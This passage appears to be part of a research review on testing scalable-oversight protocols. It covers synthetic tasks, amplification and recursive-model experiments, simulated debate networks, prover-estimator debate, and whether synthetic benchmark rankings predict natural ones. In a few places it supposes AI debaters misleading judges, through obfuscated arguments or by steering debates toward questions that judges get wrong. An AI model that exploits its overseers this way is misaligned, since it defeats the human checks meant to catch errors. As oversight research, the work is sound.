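*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) reports the same kind of limit with language models. In its opening example, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can determine whether the order matches by telling each other the types.

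The test covered 60 combinations of orders and products. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the three models had reported their probabilities exactly, so their whole loss came from the format of the message. An overseer who collects confidence ratings from specialists could lose information in the same way, even if every rating is perfectly calibrated.

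Chu and Shen also gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 entries and told another agent which entry the group needed. Messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing the question, the group answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the other agent could ask first, it answered all 100 correctly. The advantage of asking first disappeared when the table was encoded compactly enough to fit within the limit, so the result doesn't prove that a protocol must let workers ask questions. A protocol that fails a synthetic task with one message format may succeed with another.

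### The 2018 amplification experiments

The experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran on iterated amplification in 2018 used five artificial problems:

- following a fixed reshuffling of 64 items for up to 63 steps
- finding the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which depend on earlier ones
- adding up a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*
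- finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links
- finding the label of the tree to which a point belongs, in a collection of trees with one labelled point each

The reshuffling problem, called permutation powering, is the easiest to follow. It can be pictured with 64 lockers. Each contains a slip with a locker's number on it, and no two slips have the same number. You start at locker 5, go to the locker whose number is on its slip, and repeat. The problem is to work out which locker you reach after 13 steps.

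The decomposition halves the number of steps. Whoever has the 13-step question first asks where locker 5 leads after six steps, then asks where that locker leads after another six, and finally opens one locker to make the thirteenth step. Each six-step question splits into two three-step questions, and a three-step question just means opening three lockers. In symbols, if σ(*x*) is the number in locker *x*, then

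σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)))

Nobody ever has to deal with more than three short answers, and even a 63-step question needs only five levels.

For a 13-step question, the system put the two six-step questions to the current model, opened the last locker, and trained the model to give the resulting answer directly, so it didn't have to work through all the levels each time. At first the model's answers were random. It learned the two-step and three-step questions first, because those needed no help, and could then help with questions of four to seven steps, and so on. Each level was slightly less accurate than the one below, since a right answer depended on several other right answers.

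For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained a model directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown in training, and used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the "decomposition oracle", with the fewest for variable definitions and the most for network distances. Amplification's success was encouraging because the model learned largely from its own answers, which could easily have led it astray.

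But the oracle was the hand-coded algorithm, which replaced the human completely. The experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also don't show whether a model could learn the messy decompositions such tasks would need.

The network problem shows how much the algorithm contributed. To find the first stop on the way from one point to another, the algorithm asks the model for a candidate, gets a second by asking again or picking a random neighbour, and keeps the one the model rates as closer to the destination. This procedure lets the model improve on its own guesses, but a programmer had to devise it.

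The paper lists three other simplifications. A program could compute the right answers, but the method is meant for tasks where nothing can compute them. The model learned by imitating answers, although the researchers expect to train it on a reward for many important uses. The initial questions already included every kind of subquestion that would come up; a designer would otherwise have to ensure this.

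The experiments also limited information flow only for the hand-coded algorithm, which received small parts of each problem. The model read the whole problem, up to 128 facts, before answering any subquestion. The experiments therefore tested whether a model can learn from someone else's way of splitting a question, not whether workers who each see 1/32 of the input can solve the problem together.

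### Models that split their own input

Language models can now write the decomposition themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The top model sees little more than the input's length and its first few words. It writes code that splits the text into pieces, calls other models on them, and can store their answers without the top model having to read them all.

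The tasks were chosen by how the work grows with the length of the input. Finding one phrase takes hardly any more work when the input is longer. The work grows in proportion to the length on Oolong, a benchmark whose questions depend on nearly every line, and with the square of the length on OOLONG-Pairs, a variant that asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The three tasks correspond closely to looking up one loan record, counting the overdue ones and comparing every pair.

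On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the input directly. The recursive system scored 58 when the top model could call other models, and 76 when those models could make further calls, up to three levels deep. The input was only about 32,000 tokens long, roughly an eighth of what GPT-5 can read at once, so GPT-5 had all the information from the start. A version that could write code but not call other models scored 43.9, so more than half of the improvement came from the code. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the comparison still shows how easily an experimenter could wrongly conclude that splitting up the work had removed an information bottleneck.

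Code creates a further problem for the library records, because one line of Python can find a shared ID among any number of them without a worker reading any. An experiment meant to limit reading must either deny workers code or make the match depend on what the records mean. OOLONG-Pairs takes the second approach, since a solver has to classify each entry by its meaning before comparing it with others.

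The results also depend heavily on how the model splits the question. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts, and sometimes added hints on how to split them.

| Solve rate (%) | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |

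In mathematics and computer science, the recursive system did much worse than the model alone until it had the hints. The middle column alone therefore doesn't show that these problems can't be broken into parts. The hints do part of what the hand-coded algorithm did in 2018, so an experiment that gives them to GPT-5.2 no longer tests whether the system can find a good way to split a problem.

Deeper recursion can cause new problems. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on Oolong with one level of calls and 26 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to the model's frequent coding errors, which spread to the calls further down. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and answers in the wrong format. More levels should make it easier to get information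 to the right place, so an information bottleneck cannot explain these failures.

Other recent designs restrict information flow more tightly. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model working on a subproblem sees only the text belonging to that subproblem and returns only its answer. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents must solve problems such as agreeing on exactly one leader by exchanging rounds of messages with only their immediate neighbours in a network. Both designs are closer to factored cognition than a system whose top model can open any part of the input.

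### When failure counts against a protocol

The usual argument for synthetic tasks is that they test abilities that are necessary for oversight but not sufficient for it. A protocol that cannot even find a shared ID lacks such an ability, but one that can may still be very bad at judging relevance.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed protocols would work for real oversight, and that 95% of those pass the synthetic test. Suppose also that 60% of the rest pass, because many of them go wrong only where judgment is needed. A pass then raises the chance that a protocol works from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

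This depends on the test being no harder than the work it represents. Suppose the test is so hard that only half of the good protocols pass, along with 20% of the others. A failure then lowers the chance that a protocol is good to 38%, while a pass raises it to 71%. A pass is now more informative than a failure, and an experimenter who discards every protocol that fails will lose half of the good ones.

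Synthetic inputs are often harder than real ones because more of their parts have to be compared with each other. If any two of 1,024 records may conflict, the group has to compare all 523,776 pairs. Real documents seldom need so many comparisons. In the bridge report, a weight limit and a plan for heavier lorries both mention the same bridge, so a clerk could sort the passages by bridge and give each pile to one worker. If the report covers 64 bridges with 16 passages each, 64 calls would be enough. A protocol that fails when every pair has to be compared may therefore be adequate for the report.

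Real documents also repeat facts. Suppose the report states the weight limit in three places and the lorries' weight in three others, and 32 workers each receive a random 32 of its 1,024 passages. The chance that at least one worker sees both facts is about 24%, compared with 3% if each fact appears only once. A synthetic task that states every fact exactly once therefore removes a safeguard that real overseers have, though repetition is easy to add. Real documents can also be harder to check than synthetic ones, because a conflict may depend on two passages that use different names for the same bridge.

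A failure can also come from the workers instead of the protocol. Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact form, and it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When they let the same model reason for up to eight times as long, with the same prompts, it answered all 25 correctly. In another test, a smaller model, Gemma, left the question out of 32 of 50 exchanges. Neither result shows a fault in the protocol, and both might disappear with a better model.

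Success can also mislead, even about information flow. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a popular synthetic task in which a model traces a variable through a long text. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when it read all 8,192 tokens and 98.4% when a search tool gave it at most 2,048 of them. The score barely fell because the filler was unrelated to the variables, so the tool could easily tell them apart. A high score on this task is therefore not evidence that a system can handle the whole text.

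They fix this by making the filler out of the same material as the problem. They generate arithmetic word problems from a network of quantities, then add quantities that depend on the original ones but never affect them. The additions sound as relevant as the rest but leave the answer unchanged. With this filler, the search tool could no longer separate what mattered from what didn't, and the model did far better when it read everything.

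### Controls that separate the causes

An experimenter can rule out many of these explanations with little effort. The most useful control, which Chu and Shen include, is to give one copy of the model all the evidence and ask it the same question. If this copy also fails, the split is not the cause. Chu and Shen also record which facts reach the model that gives the final answer, which distinguishes facts that were never sent from facts that the model received but misused. When the input is too long for one model to read, the experimenter can run the control on a smaller version of the task.

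It also helps to run the task once with a good decomposition supplied and once without. If the group succeeds only when it receives the decomposition, it has trouble choosing how to split the question. A third run with a larger reasoning allowance would detect the sort of failure that Chu and Shen found with the long table.

For the shared IDs, the arithmetic gives a stricter check. Suppose exactly one pair of records matches, the workers can neither route the records nor exchange notes, and the group must name the matching pair so that guessing doesn't help. With *c* calls, up to 1,056, the group can see at most *c*/1,056 of all pairs. It should find the match at most 3% of the time with 32 calls and at most 50% of the time with 528.

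If the group finds the match half the time with only 32 calls, it has a shortcut that the experimenter overlooked, perhaps because the generator always puts the duplicate right after the original. If the group uses all 1,056 calls in the best arrangement and still finds the match only 80% of the time, the workers are missing duplicates in the text they read. Only a score that rises along the predicted line and reaches 100% suggests that the limit on reading is causing the failures.

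## Simulating networks of claims instead of texts

An experimenter can use loan records to isolate a limit on reading, but that task doesn't involve an argument. In an argument, claims support or undermine one another, and a judge who hears only some of them can reach the wrong conclusion. The 2026 proposal for synthetic scalable oversight simulates this structure without any text. A program draws a random network of claims, very small agents learn to argue or cooperate inside it, and the experimenter compares protocols by the results. So far only a model of mathematicians working together has been built, and the versions with a debate and a judge are still proposals.

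### What the researchers built

Each theorem in the network appears as two points, one for its being true and one for its being false, and the links show how much a proof of one point would help to prove another. The program fixes which theorems are true and hides this from the agents, who have to prove or disprove certain target theorems quickly. An agent sees a limited number of theorems at a time. It can try to prove a statement, conjecture a new one, or estimate whether one is true. The program uses the network to determine what happens, so the agents never read or write any mathematics. They can publish their results or keep them private.

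The researchers next chose a distribution for drawing random networks. They used the Barabási–Albert model, which adds points one at a time and tends to link each new point to those that already have many links. This produces a few central theorems and many peripheral ones, a pattern also found in the internet and academic citations. The researchers also set the probabilities of truth values and link strengths jointly, so a theorem that follows easily from a true one is usually true too.

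The agents then learned by trial and error. Their models had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and dozens of full training runs took minutes on one machine with eight graphics processors.

At that price, the researchers could also search for better rules for rewarding the agents, which they call mechanisms. Each mechanism is a neural network with under 500 parameters that keeps a running record for every agent and statement and assigns rewards. A search over about 4,000 mechanisms found one that beat three hand-made rules: rewarding everyone when a target is proved, running a prediction market, and rewarding any proof at all.

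This is good evidence that the search works, but the problem involved no oversight. The program can always determine whether a proof has succeeded, so there is no judge to mislead. The highest of 4,000 noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so anyone repeating the search should score the winner again on fresh networks. The researchers acknowledge that the winning mechanism is hard to interpret. They have not yet tried what they consider the ultimate test of such a model, letting the trained agents direct real language models that do the proving.

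### The right answer in a simulated debate

The simplest proposed debate uses a network whose points are claims and whose links record how the judge thinks the claims bear on one another. One claim is the question under debate. Two debaters, who can see the whole network, take turns revealing claims. The program calculates how probable the judge would find that claim given only what has been revealed, and rewards the debaters accordingly. It scores the debate by comparing this result with the same calculation for the whole network, so the right answer is whatever the judge would conclude after seeing all of it.

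This definition makes a vague question precise. Nobody has an answer key for whether the bridge report gives too little weight to people who would lose their homes, but once every argument has a numerical weight, a program can calculate the informed judge's verdict to any number of decimal places.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds on a claim and hears one argument, which multiplies the odds by 4. Another argument, which nobody mentions, would have divided the odds by 8.

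Judge's verdict: odds of 4 to 1, or 80%

Full network: odds of 4 / 8 = 1 to 2, or 33%

The judge made no mistake in handling the argument they heard, but their answer was still 47 percentage points from the right one. The cause was an information bottleneck, as in the loan example, where no worker saw both copies of a record.

Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the arguments are independent evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed this case for a judge who will hear only a few arguments. Each debater uses their strongest ones, and the judge's error depends on how much stronger one side's unused arguments are than the other's. They also suggested modelling debates as networks of linked claims, some years before the new proposal. Their judge, like the simulated one, ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal, whereas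 a real official who hears no reply to an argument might reasonably conclude that there isn't one.

A more elaborate proposal limits how many claims the judge can rule on, and the goal is to find the protocol whose final estimate comes closest to the full-network answer. In another proposal, agents pay to run experiments and then predict the results of certain target experiments. This version depends less on the judge, because opinions about the arguments don't change the result of a real experiment.

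### Whether the informed judge is right

The definition assumes a single judge. Suppose a second judge thinks the unmentioned argument should divide the odds by 2 instead of 8. After seeing everything, this judge puts the claim at 67% and the first puts it at 33%. More discussion won't necessarily resolve their disagreement. The safety researchers in *TASTE* still often disagreed after discussion, though they had not heard every possible argument.

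An experimenter can generate several judges and check whether a protocol leads each one to their own informed verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes a similar setup in natural language. Each model acting as a judge receives a prior belief, and in some versions a demographic profile, then deliberates with other judges over three rounds. Neither method determines whose verdict should count when the informed judges disagree.

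A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. Suppose the judge likes the claim and gives the argument against it only half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, so that the argument divides the odds by about 2.8. The informed verdict is then 59%, whereas an unbiased judge would reach 33%. If the experimenter builds the bias into the links, 59% becomes the right answer, and a protocol that corrected the bias would lose points. If the bias is left out, there is nothing for a protocol to correct. Either way, the score measures only whether the arguments reached the judge, not how well the judge weighed them.

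Values are harder still, because reading the arguments can change them. Suppose an argument about shorter journeys multiplies the odds of an official approving the bridge plan by 4 if read first, but only by 2 if read after letters from families who would lose their homes. The letters divide the odds by 3 in either order. After reading both, an official who started at even odds ends up at 57% and approves the plan if the argument came first, but ends up at 40% and rejects it if the letters did. This can't happen with the simulated judge, because its calculation ignores the order of the claims.

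Philosophers have discussed a similar definition called *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. *On the limits of idealized values* raises the problem of indeterminacy, among others, and concludes that without strong empirical assumptions the view is ill-suited to provide a privileged standard. An experimenter could respond by choosing one order of reading and treating the result as correct, but they would then be deciding whose reflection counts before the experiment starts.

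The definition also fails when the question is badly posed. Suppose the question is whether transit design A is better than design B. The network then contains the judge's informed view of that comparison. A debater could point out that more buses would beat both designs, but would earn no reward for it, because it doesn't change which design is better. A protocol could therefore match the full network perfectly while the city builds the wrong thing. The experimenter could add and score a claim about whether either design serves the city's purpose, but then the agents wouldn't have to notice the problem themselves.

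### What prover-estimator debate assumes

The main alternative for studying problems too large for people to check is to prove mathematically that a protocol rewards honesty. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) do this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* for a protocol meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, which everyone knows contain a flaw that nobody can find. For example, a dishonest debater argues that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but if it is the product of two large primes, neither can tell which range contains a factor.

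In their protocol, one AI, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then labels the probability of one subclaim too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a human can judge directly. The estimator never has to find the flaw. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, it can give each a 99% chance of being true, and the prover can't gain by correcting those probabilities.

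The guarantee that an honest prover wins requires the prover to know the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. It also requires a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies favour. With 24 studies, 16 are favourable, and the majority disappears if four of those, picked at random, are wrong. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps is much more delicate because a single bad step ruins it. A 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certainty, so ρ is 100.

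The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about a thousand for the drug studies and ten billion for the proof. If no stable argument exists, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still gains little on average. Stability is also easy to define wrongly, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of it.

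It is unclear how often real questions have stable arguments. Before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) argued in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument. But they also asked whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell that they were independent. The reader of the ten favourable safety papers had the same difficulty in judging independence. Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, commented that true claims without a stable argument seem easy to find, though they may be rare.

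| | Prover-estimator debate | Simplest simulated debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | What follows from human answers to the simplest questions | What the judge would conclude from every argument |
| Debaters | Limited, with similar abilities | Know every argument and have unlimited computing power |
| Arguments | The honest side has a stable one | Come from a chosen random distribution |
| Result applies to | Any problems that meet the assumptions | Networks like the ones generated |

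Both approaches make human judgment the standard. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes that the theory assumes a full computation using human answers would be safe, and that debate avoids running all of it. He suggests a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and a protocol that lets the sceptical debater overrule that fraction of the answers. The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the fraction without ground truth. Irving replied that a larger team with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. His fallback, which he admitted "isn't amazing", was to raise the fraction the debater may overrule until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little.

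The approaches differ most in what they assume about the debaters. In the simplest simulation, debaters know everything, so obfuscated arguments cannot arise, and a protocol's success there doesn't test it on the problem that prover-estimator debate was designed for. The researchers say they could relax this assumption by letting agents discover arguments gradually, as agents do in the mathematics model. They could then use a simulation to help the theory by measuring how often an honest debater can find a stable argument in networks of a given kind.

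### Why the choice of networks decides the result

Suppose the arguments for a claim together multiply its odds by 32, and the only argument against it divides them by 8. Starting from even odds, a judge who hears every argument should give the claim a probability of 80%. If each debater can make only one argument, the result depends on how the case for the claim is divided. If it is a single strong argument, the judge hears everything and says 80%. If it is five weaker arguments that each double the odds, the judge hears only one of them and says 20%. The protocol therefore looks much better in the first case than in the second, although the protocol and the right answer are the same in both.

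Other features of a network matter as much. Kovařík and Carey describe claims that are true only if all of their many parts hold. The honest side has to establish every part, while the other side only has to avoid helping. A distribution with many such claims will make short debates look bad. They also warn that a protocol might look very good when arguments are highly clustered and very bad when they are not.

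Published proofs and papers, the obvious data for calibrating the distribution, are a biased sample. Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, excludes second proofs of theorems it already has, although different proofs often generalize in different ways. It also lacks pointless theorems because nobody bothers to record them. In a simulation without pointless theorems, rewarding agents for any proof looks sensible because every proof is worth something. Research papers probably have the same bias, since they omit most of the bad arguments a debater might try.

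Working records might be better. Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform that tracked how results depended on one another while Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. That total includes only successes, so calibration would also need records of failed attempts and duplicated work. The researchers suggest asking language models to list many statements relevant to a question and how they are connected. Another idea is to compare strong models with weak ones, which bring up more irrelevant topics, and extrapolate to ideas that even a weak model wouldn't mention.

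In a debate, the links represent how people respond to arguments, and they also need calibrating. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls for careful experiments on human judgment that use no machine learning. Such experiments could measure how much a given argument changes people's judgments.

Trained debaters won't argue like ordinary people, so a simulation calibrated on even a perfect sample of ordinary arguments may contain too few of the arguments that debaters would learn to exploit. Irving similarly points out that if human judges are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally receive, debaters could learn to steer nearly every debate into that 1%.

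A simulation alone can't show that its networks are unrealistic, so the researchers' next milestone is a simulated debate that ranks protocols in the same order as natural-language experiments on questions with known answers. A ranking is a sensible target because a designer needs one to choose a protocol, and the simulation can get it right even if its scores are inaccurate.

Matching one short ranking would prove little, however. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, a single AI adviser and no AI help. Three options can be ranked in only six orders, so a simulation that ranked them at random would be right one time in six. With five protocols, the chance falls to one in 120. But Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing experiments,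 most of them on debate, do not generalize to other protocols, which leaves few longer rankings to match. The researchers also expect to adjust their networks of claims as they work, so they would need to set aside some rankings that they do not use to make the adjustments.

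## Testing whether synthetic scores predict scores on natural material

Like the simulated debates, any synthetic task, with or without text, may rank systems differently than natural material would. An experimenter can check this by scoring many systems on both kinds of task and comparing the rankings. Published comparisons mostly rank language models or training methods rather than oversight protocols, so they are indirect evidence about oversight, but they show what makes a synthetic task a good or bad predictor.

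### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it averages 0 for unrelated rankings. Number the systems from best to worst on each task, let *d* be the difference between a system's two ranks, and let *n* be the number of systems. If no systems tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

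Suppose five models answer questions about invented loan records and about a real bridge report, and then take an easier version of the loan test. Their scores, in percent, are as follows.

| Model | Loan records | Bridge report | Easier loan records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 62 | 99.0 |
| B | 88 | 66 | 98.5 |
| C | 80 | 51 | 99.5 |
| D | 71 | 40 | 100.0 |
| E | 60 | 43 | 98.0 |

A and B swap places between the first two tasks, and so do D and E. Four models each move by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is a strong correlation, but a random ordering of five models would do at least as well one time in 15. Someone who used the loan records to pick the best model would still pick A, although B does better on the report.

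The easier version has 200 questions, and no model misses more than four. Five equally good models could easily produce that spread by luck. Here luck puts D first, although D is the worst on the bridge report. Σ*d*² rises to 28 and ρ falls to 1 − 168/120 = −0.4. Only the synthetic task has changed, and it is now so easy that its scores can't distinguish the models, which is called a ceiling effect. A task that nearly every model fails has the same problem, called a floor effect. If every model scores exactly 100, they all tie and ρ is undefined.

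A low correlation can therefore mean that the synthetic task measures the wrong thing, or that it is too easy or too hard. Difficulty is much easier to fix, since a generator can usually make the problems harder.

The correlation also depends on which systems are tested. If they range from very weak models to very strong ones, almost any two tasks will rank most of them in the same order. A high correlation across such a range is poor evidence that the task can separate two systems of similar strength, which is usually what the designer of a protocol wants to do.

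### Language models on long documents

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 language models on seven categories of long-document task. Most categories resembled practical uses, such as answering questions about novels, summarising legal documents, and ranking search results by relevance. The paper compared these results with scores on synthetic tasks for 35 of the models, all trained to follow instructions, using inputs of 128K tokens.

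No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the natural ones. The best-known synthetic task, needle in a haystack, hides one sentence among unrelated essays and asks the model to find it. Its correlation with each natural task was at most 0.8. The RULER suite adds harder searches and also asks the model to trace variables and find the most common words in a list. The correlation between its average score and each natural task was below 0.85.

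Ceiling and floor effects explain much of this, since most models scored either perfectly or close to zero on the needle test. Of the seven models for which Yen and colleagues give detailed scores, five scored 100 on the needle test at the full length but between 5.9 and 50.0 at ranking search results. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 36.2 on the needle test but was the best of the seven at ranking search results, with 59.7. For these seven models, ρ between the two tasks works out to 0.13.

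Tasks with more distracting surrounding text were better predictors. One RULER task surrounds the needle with similar needles, and models' scores on it were spread between 0 and 100. Questions that people had written about Wikipedia predicted even better. For these, the experimenters filled the input with passages that a search system rated as relevant but that lacked the answer. Scores on one such set, HotpotQA, had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about novels. The arithmetic problems of *GSM-∞* also needed filler that resembles the evidence.

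These correlations need qualifying because scores on the natural tasks often correlated poorly with one another. Scores for answering with citations, and for learning a new classification from examples in the input, correlated poorly with those in most other categories. No synthetic task could have predicted scores on all of them, so a designer has to decide which natural task the synthetic one should predict.

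Second, the scoring of the natural task can be at fault. Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. On summaries of novels, GPT-4o scored 17.0 on ROUGE and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3. When Yen and colleagues had a model check the individual claims in each summary instead, GPT-4o scored 32.9 and Llama scored 15.3. Scores on a good synthetic task would have correlated poorly with the ROUGE scores, and the experimenter might have blamed the synthetic task.

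A model's score on finding facts can also be a poor predictor, because using the facts is a separate skill. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts and the question. With the longest filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when blank space replaced the irrelevant text, by up to 8.5 points for GPT-4o and up to 67.6 for Claude 3.5.

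The ceiling problem persists in newer models. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared three ways for a model to keep track of where words are in a text: the standard method, "hard clipping", which abruptly suppresses part of the position signal, and "soft clipping", their own proposal, which suppresses it gradually. They trained Llama 3 8B with each method on texts of up to 64K tokens.

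| Score | Standard | Hard clipping | Soft clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test, 64K tokens | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Summaries, 64K tokens | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| Needle test, 256K tokens | 60.5 | 57.0 | 78.5 |
| Summaries, 256K tokens | 9.1 | 8.6 | 32.4 |

At 64K tokens, scores on the needle test did not distinguish the methods, although soft clipping scored nearly three times as high as the standard method on summaries. Scores on other synthetic tasks also failed to distinguish the methods, even though they were well below the maximum. On a lookup task, all three methods scored 6.2% at 8K tokens and stayed within one percentage point of one another up to 32K. On a number-finding task, nearly every score was around 35%, regardless of method or length.

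Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic tasks are poor proxies for real performance, but their figures are also what we would expect if a synthetic task can predict natural tasks that need the same skill, provided that it is hard enough to spread the scores. At 256K tokens, the needle test is hard enough to separate the methods, and it ranks them in the same order as the summaries do. At 128K tokens, hard clipping scores best on the version with similar needles. It also scores best on answering questions from retrieved passages, which is a more similar skill, but not on summaries. With only three methods to rank, neither match proves much on its own.

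### Question-answering methods

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, provide the best evidence for synthetic tasks. They compared how 32 benchmarks rank 20 methods of building question-answering systems from 2016 to 2020. They trained every method afresh on each benchmark, which tests whether a method that is better on one kind of material is also better on another. This is closer to a protocol designer's question than a comparison of finished models, because a protocol is also a method that people apply to new material.

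They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of methods that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example with five models, the loan records and the bridge report put eight of the ten pairs in the same order, so τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The same rankings gave a ρ of 0.8, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

Six benchmarks written by people agreed well with one another, with τ between 0.69 and 0.94. The synthetic benchmarks varied enormously:

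- bAbI, a set of toy stories generated from a simulated world, agreed poorly with the natural benchmarks. Most methods scored either almost perfectly or no better than chance.
- A benchmark made of random words did better. Each passage was 150 random words, and each question was a garbled copy of part of the passage with one word missing. It ranked older methods much as natural benchmarks did, but not methods that start from a pretrained language model.
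- A benchmark built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, ranked both kinds of method much as natural benchmarks did. Its passages were strings of facts such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", with hardly a grammatical sentence among them.

The Wikidata benchmark probably worked because it uses different names for the same thing. A question might call Decatur "The River City" and Mae Jemison "Human", so a method has to recognise a paraphrase, as it does on natural questions. When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names, every method scored almost perfectly and the benchmark could no longer rank them. A designer can copy this approach by working out what makes the natural task difficult and building that into the synthetic one. But all these benchmarks ask for a word or short phrase from a passage, so none tests whether the approach would work for weighing evidence or choosing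 between values.

The same measure gave a much worse result for another skill, handling new combinations of familiar parts, such as the command "turn left after jump twice". In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) ranked six methods on 18 tests of this skill, drawn from two synthetic datasets and two written by people.

| Tests compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Natural with natural | 0.54 |
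| Synthetic with synthetic | 0.22 |
| Synthetic with natural | 0.19 |
| A test with itself, after retraining | 0.76 |

The last row is a practical upper limit, because the ranking on a single test changed when Sun and colleagues retrained the methods from different random starting points. Compared with that limit, 0.54 is respectable but 0.19 is low. The synthetic tests agreed with one another hardly any better than they agreed with the natural ones, so they do not seem to share a single "synthetic" skill that fails to transfer. Evidence about one synthetic task is therefore weak evidence about another.

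Floor effects are partly responsible here too. On one of the synthetic tests, five of the six methods scored below 1% and the sixth scored 95%. The natural tests were also more likely to agree with each other because they came from only two datasets, and tests from the same dataset tended to agree whatever kind of combination they tested.

### When more realism does not help

Making a synthetic task look more natural may not make its scores better predictors of scores on natural material. Liu and colleagues replaced the passages in their random-word benchmark with Wikipedia text but garbled the questions as before, so the task was still to match a garbled phrase. For methods that use a pretrained model, τ with the natural benchmarks was still only −0.19.

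Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, varied realism more systematically, though in the training data rather than the tests. They trained Llama 3 8B on different versions of three tasks, then tested it on the real versions. The tasks were answering a question from one fact, answering a question from three linked facts, and citing the two documents that support a claim. Scores are given as F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

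| Training data | One fact | Three linked facts | Citing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Most realistic synthetic | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Best synthetic | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Symbols only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| No extra training | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

On questions about one fact, Llama did worse after training on the most realistic synthetic data than with no extra training. The best synthetic version for these questions kept the varied surrounding text but replaced real names with invented four-character codes. For questions about three linked facts, the best synthetic version put realistic facts among repetitive padding. No synthetic version was best on all three tasks. Real data was better than synthetic data for Llama on every task, but a second model, Mistral 7B, scored slightly higher on linked facts after synthetic training (0.23) than after real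 training (0.20).

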